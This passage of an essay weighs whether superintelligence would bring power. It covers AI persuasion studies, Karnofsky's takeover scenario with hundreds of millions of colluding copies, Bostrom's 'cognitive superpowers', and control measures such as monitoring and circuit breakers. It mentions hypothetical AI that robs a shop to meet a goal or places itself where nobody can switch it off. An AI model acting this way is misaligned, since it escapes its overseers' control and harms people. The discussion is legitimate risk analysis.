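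An invented example shows why. Suppose a simple model of football results has an average Brier score of 0.240, compared with 0.250 for always guessing 50%. A market with a root-mean-square error 3% lower than the model's would score about 0.226. That 3% reduction more than doubles the improvement over guessing, from 0.010 to 0.024. It could be a large part of all the improvement possible if most of the remaining error is irreducible, but we can't tell from the percentage alone whether it is.

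### Many small bets

A very small advantage can matter to someone who can use it often. Suppose a gambler finds bets at even odds on events that have a 51% chance. Knowing this instead of assuming 50% improves her expected Brier score by only 0.0001. If she stakes 2% of her money each time, 50 separate bets will typically make her about 1% richer, but 10,000 will typically multiply her money by about seven. Placing 10,000 bets would take her 19 years at ten a week, but a program that placed 200 a week could do it in one year.

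AI forecasters are already making money this way. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and that the company FutureSearch gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September. These are some of the winners, and we hear less about people whose programs lost money. Gains are also limited because each bet moves the price. When Alexander asked the Preseen developer whether he could repeat this, the developer said his AI had already taken the easy money.

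Insurers, shops and hospitals also make large numbers of similar decisions, so a program slightly better than their staff could save them a lot. But a government deciding whether to go to war gets little from a forecast one percentage point more accurate. It also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse at them than at ordinary forecasts. Experts there think AI has improved but is still behind the best superforecasters.

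### Debaters against chatbots

If Hosu were right that only a brain can model another brain well at a practical cost, people should easily beat machines at persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human persuader who argued for one of ten British policies. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. Participants rated their agreement with the policy out of 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

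| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight more hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

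The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader gave them false information.

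At human speed, the AI only matched the debaters, so the experiments don't suggest that it understood people better than they did. But these were some of the best debaters in the world, so it must have understood people well enough for this task. A machine doesn't seem to need a brain like ours to persuade someone in a short written conversation. Hosu may still be right about face-to-face meetings, or about winning someone's trust over years.

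The fourth experiment measured behavior instead of self-reports. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to AI, and others to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

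### Acting against one's own interest

None of these experiments meets the condition in Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and very little by giving away up to £1. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's advantage might be different when more is at stake.

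The debaters and canvassers also worked alone and without tools. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text, which also stopped them from pasting in prepared answers. Because AI won by producing more facts per minute, a few debaters with a shared file of good arguments might have closed much of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore say that their prediction is untested.

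Their reason for making it, that trained people were already near the limit in persuasion, looks weaker, though. Some of the best-trained people available changed opinions by text several points less than a machine did with an ordinary supply of facts and faster typing. Persuading people to do something that harms them may be different, because they have a reason to resist and may ask a friend for advice. But this concerns how people protect themselves, and it doesn't show that human persuaders have reached the limit.

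The effect of persuasion fades with time, which would give the victim some protection. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's behaviour for long. Human fraudsters deal with this by staying in touch with their victims for weeks or months, and a program could do the same with thousands of people at once. The experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

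Fred Heiding and colleagues came a little closer to the condition in 2024. They sent 101 volunteers scam-style emails that tried to get them to click a link. When AI had researched and written the emails by itself, 54% of recipients clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for standard spam. The AI models are now two years out of date, and people who click a link by mistake don't know they are acting against their own interest. Persuading someone who does know would be much harder, for a machine or for a person.

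## Does superior intelligence bring power?

A machine might gain control over people by winning their trust or money. According to premise 5, greater intelligence would help very little with this, because power over people and resources comes from other things. If that is right, a superintelligence could control almost nothing in the world even if it understood the world far better than anyone.

### Heirs and insiders

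Hosu thinks people see clever men and women in powerful positions and wrongly conclude that cleverness put them there. In his example, a king passes over a million abler subjects and makes his son the heir. The heir needed to be both clever and the king's son, and Hosu suspects that being the king's son matters more. As an extreme case, he says the same families have controlled most of Italy's wealth for hundreds or even thousands of years.

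He exaggerates, but some evidence supports the general idea. The economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti compared tax records from Florence in 1427 and 2011, and found that people with the surnames of rich fifteenth-century families still tended to earn more. But people whose surnames ranked near the top in 1427 earned only about 5% more than those whose surnames ranked near the bottom.

A machine also differs from the king's subjects in that powerful people can buy it. The well-connected bank that Hosu expects to beat a trading machine would have more reason than anyone to buy it, since a better trader earns more with billions than with thousands. The bank's owners would take the profits, so their power would grow first. The machine might gain some power too if the owners let it make decisions that nobody checked.

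One reader of Hosu's second essay replied that a superintelligence would need only an internet connection. It could break into computers through unknown security flaws, hold millions of charming phone conversations at once, and do every remote job on earth. Hosu answered that defences improve too. He said mass phone calls no longer work because everyone makes them, and he expects spam filters to be a match for a superintelligence by the time one exists. In his view, intelligence works only in contests against other intelligence, and those contests favour whoever is already on top.

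This doesn't address the remote jobs, because doing accounts or designing bridges isn't mainly a contest. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. A machine that did them all would be involved in a large part of the economy, even if its owners kept the money.

### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) admits that his definition equated intelligence with power, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who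 ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, then "the physicists are not running the world", and the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

A definition between these two is possible, because general intelligence includes reasoning about people. Working out what a rival wants or how a committee will vote takes thought, but someone can be good at it and still have no power. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills, but he objects that AI companies are training their systems for jobs such as coding, which have little to do with gaining power.

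Swedish figures help show how much intelligence matters for reaching top positions. Barak and Edelman cite them in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, which used the Swedish army's cognitive tests of men. Scores are in standard deviations above the average man, and pay is per year.

| Occupation | Average score | Average pay (thousands of kronor) |
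|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Leaders scored above average in intelligence but below doctors. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above average.

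Intelligence seems to help men somewhat in becoming heads of large companies, but other things matter much more. Suppose one man in a thousand runs a large company, and that these men have the most of whatever mixture of talent, luck and connections it takes. They would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in that mixture. They average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, so the correlation between the two is roughly 0.25. Some benefit from intelligence also fits the higher scores among heads of larger companies. But these are differences between people, and the correlation might not hold for a mind far outside the human range.

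Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who built high-pressure steam engines, died poor, but Britain had many people like him, and together they helped it build an empire. Patel also cites a strong correlation between countries' average IQs and their success. This is weaker evidence, because many of those averages come from small or unrepresentative samples, and schooling raises both test scores and incomes. He expects automated companies to beat human ones through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI to outwit everybody, though this may be little better for people in the losing companies.

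### Rulers and their physicists

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts Patel's point that the most powerful people aren't the cleverest, but adds that "they hire all the physicists". Intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, since a person also needs courage and goals. The essay argues that a computer needs no courage, that people will give it goals, and that it can hire both people and other AIs.

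The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, made the United States far more powerful, but they didn't control the bombs. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he first made his surrender terms public and Japan refused them. The petition didn't reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. The scientists depended on an army and a government that could manage without any one of them. If machines ran the laboratory, the factory and much of the army's planning, the people in charge might find it harder to overrule them.

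Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent that situation. They think discussions of AI should focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. They expect AI to become more capable, but a capable system becomes dangerous only if it also acquires power, which they think society can prevent. Companies can give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They also expect companies to test a system on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones, so a robot that robbed a shop because someone had asked for paperclips quickly would never get a more important job.

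This is sensible advice, but it changes premise 5. If capable machines stay weak because people choose to restrict them, then intelligence tends to bring power, and safety depends on keeping the restrictions. Businesses have a reason to loosen them whenever checking a machine's work costs more than its occasional mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that badly controlled systems lose money, and point out that Waymo, the self-driving car company with the strongest reputation for safety, outlasted more aggressive rivals. But their analysis leaves out military AI, and armies may care more about defeating an enemy than about avoiding accidents.

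### Six superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that a machine might use to gain control. He argues that a machine with only the first, the ability to improve AI systems, could use it to acquire the other five. The table shows the list and Barak and Edelman's answers.

| Superpower | What the machine could do | Barak and Edelman's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve AI systems, including itself | Limits on hardware may hold it back |
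| Strategizing | Make plans to reach distant goals | The world is too unpredictable for very elaborate plans |
| Social manipulation | Get people to do what it wants | More intelligence soon stops helping |
| Hacking | Break into computer systems | This is a job for engineers, not leaders |
| Technology research | Invent new tools and weapons | As for hacking |
| Economic productivity | Earn money through skilled work | As for hacking |

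The last three answers explain why a machine with these skills might not become the head of a company or a country. But a machine that could break into a bank's computers would not need a position at the bank to gain power.

Barak and Edelman argue that greater intelligence is little help in manipulating others, since it doesn't help a person talk a dog out of a bone. But most owners can get the bone by offering meat. Even if the dog keeps the bone, its owner decides where the dog lives, when it eats and whether it has puppies. People can also follow an argument, which dogs can't, and AI has already changed more minds in text conversations than champion debaters did.

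### Strength in numbers

Katja Grace gives a different reason for doubting that one clever machine could take over. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she argues that people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean without having invented shipping or refrigeration. Today's geniuses live much as the average American does.

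A machine slightly cleverer than a person should be able to do slightly more than a person, not more than a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. Grace thinks that people who expect one such machine to invent better weapons than a whole country overestimate it by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes up that factor with copies. Karnofsky assumes machines no cleverer than people. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run a great many copies:

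copies running for a year = computing used in training / computing one copy uses in a year

For example, if training took 10³⁰ calculations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ a second, there could be about 300 million copies. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million for a system built around 2036, which is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over a thousand times the staff of Google. The copies could earn money to pay for more computers. He argues that such a population could find human allies, acquire property where nobody could switch it off, and eventually overpower everyone else.

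The number of copies is uncertain, since if each needed ten times as much computing, there would be a tenth as many. Karnofsky also asks readers to suppose that the machines "for some weird reason" all work together against people. He argues only that they could win if they tried.

Grace agrees that enough machine thinking could take over, but she doubts that all of it would be available to do so. Most copies would be busy with their owners' work. They would have no vote or property, their wages would go to their owners, and people might not trust them with important jobs. She also argues that the usual case for an AI takeover seems to prove that corporations will destroy humanity, since they too have goals and can do far more than any individual. One difference is that people in a corporation can refuse an order or call the police, while copies of one program might all obey.

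Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that Grace's objections either have been answered in existing work or no longer apply if the argument for risk is changed slightly. Her point about the Manhattan Project is indeed much weaker if there are a hundred thousand machines instead of one, but her point about owners applies however many copies there are.

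Barak and Edelman object that people wouldn't face the machines alone, because they would have AI systems of their own. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that in chess, a person and a computer together could beat the best computer for some years, but by about 2013 the person had nothing to add. But people could still win by letting loyal machines do the fighting. Karnofsky worries that the machines people relied on might side with the others. The dispute therefore depends on whether people can build AI systems that stay loyal, and premise 5 doesn't help answer that.

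### Long plans

Taking over the world would presumably need a plan that lasted years. Barak and Edelman think superhuman reasoning would add little to such a plan, because forecasts become less accurate over longer periods, until a sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb. They compare a company whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers with one in which machines do everything. They expect the AI engineers to be enormously useful, because anyone can check whether a bridge design works, but they expect an AI chief executive to have much less of an advantage. It might propose a major sacrifice, like giving up a queen in chess, with no explanation short enough for a person to follow, and a sensible board would hesitate to go along with it.

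But small advantages can add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed. If each has a 90% chance, the plan succeeds 12% of the time. A better planner who raised each chance to 95% would succeed 36% of the time, about three times as often. This works only if better thinking can improve the odds of each step. If the remaining 10% is pure chance, nobody can do better than 12%.

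Good generals and founders also don't fix all 20 steps in advance, but change their plans as events unfold. A machine that noticed changes sooner could do well without seeing years ahead. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay added that a machine would need to find only one plan that people couldn't match, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that no such plan exists.

They also doubted that companies could easily train a long-term planner. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from rewards. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, the program will reach a reward 10 steps away about 35% of the time, but one 100 steps away less than once in 30,000 attempts. When they wrote this in 2022, the method had worked mainly in games. Companies have since used it to train models on programming tasks with many steps, partly by starting with models that already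 make fewer mistakes. Running a country for ten years is much harder to practise, because nobody can go back and try again.

### Machines made of diamond

Some accounts of an AI takeover depend on an invention. In one account by Yudkowsky, an AI designs "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines made largely of carbon that copy themselves, spread through the air and kill everyone at once. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examines whether such machines are feasible, with advice on the experiments from Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham.

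The idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed in the 1980s that machines could build things by putting molecules exactly where they were needed. In 1989 physicists at IBM took a first step when they used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, at a temperature close to absolute zero. But those atoms only rested on a surface, while a diamond machine part would need strong chemical bonds in exactly the right places. Moriarty received a five-year grant in 2008 to test the method, but by 2023 nobody had reported making a working diamond machine with it. Much of the work is getting the microscope's tip into the right shape, largely by trial and error.

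Premise 3 seems to hold here. A superintelligence might need fewer experiments than Moriarty did, but it would be trying to do something nobody has done, with slow equipment. At one atom a minute, a machine of a million atoms would take almost two years to assemble, and an ordinary bacterium has about a hundred billion. Machines that built other machines would go much faster, but somebody would have to make the first one.

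A takeover that depended on this invention would therefore probably involve years of laboratory work, which people might notice. Other methods might be much quicker. titotal told a critic that the study examined one method Yudkowsky had proposed and was not meant to disprove AI risk as a whole.

### From irrelevance to safety

A superintelligence could be dangerous even if it added nothing to science. Kelly told his readers to relax because thinking alone can't produce sudden breakthroughs. Curing Alzheimer's disease does require knowledge that nobody has, but a great deal of harm requires only technology that already exists.

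In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded money to unlock them. English hospitals had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The people behind it made no scientific discovery. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Defences do improve, as Hosu says, but they protect only those who use them.

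His claim that intelligence helps only in contests against other intelligence is also less reassuring than he thinks, because wars, frauds and break-ins are such contests. Grace lists competitive tasks among those with plenty of room for improvement. Forks can hardly get any better, but a fighter pilot benefits from being better than the enemy however good both of them are. A machine could therefore be almost useless for treating cancer and still win a conflict.

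Attackers have a further advantage, since they often need to succeed only once. If a company has 1,000 computers and each independently has a 99.9% chance of resisting an attack, the chance that they all resist is only about 37%. One break-in needn't be a disaster, because careful companies divide their networks so that an intruder can't get far. But AI is starting to be able to move beyond the first computer. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that a model had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could do the same to a well-protected company.

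Defenders can use the same models. Narayanan and Kapoor think this often gives defenders the advantage, because they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone else finds them. Google already uses language models to look for flaws in widely used free software. This approach should work well for companies that update their software every week, but it would help less at a hospital whose scanner runs on a program the manufacturer no longer maintains.

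None of this requires the machine to have power of its own, because a government or a criminal gang could direct it. In that case, premise 5 offers no protection. If Hosu is right that power stays with those who already have it, those people will probably also get the best machines.

Taking permanent control of the world would be much harder than attacking a network, because somebody would have to keep the power stations running afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled out a collision. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that nuclear war is a better comparison, because the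 outcome depends on billions of choices that nobody has made yet.

The machine would also need a reason to try. Grace says that taking over the universe might help a little with her search for romance but would take an absurd amount of effort and resources, and she thinks the same is true for nearly every human goal. It might be easier for a machine, particularly if people had already put machines in charge of factories and weapons, but she sees no proof that it would be easy enough to be worth attempting. She still thinks it is reasonable to worry about humanity's survival, but she does not think disaster is overwhelmingly likely.
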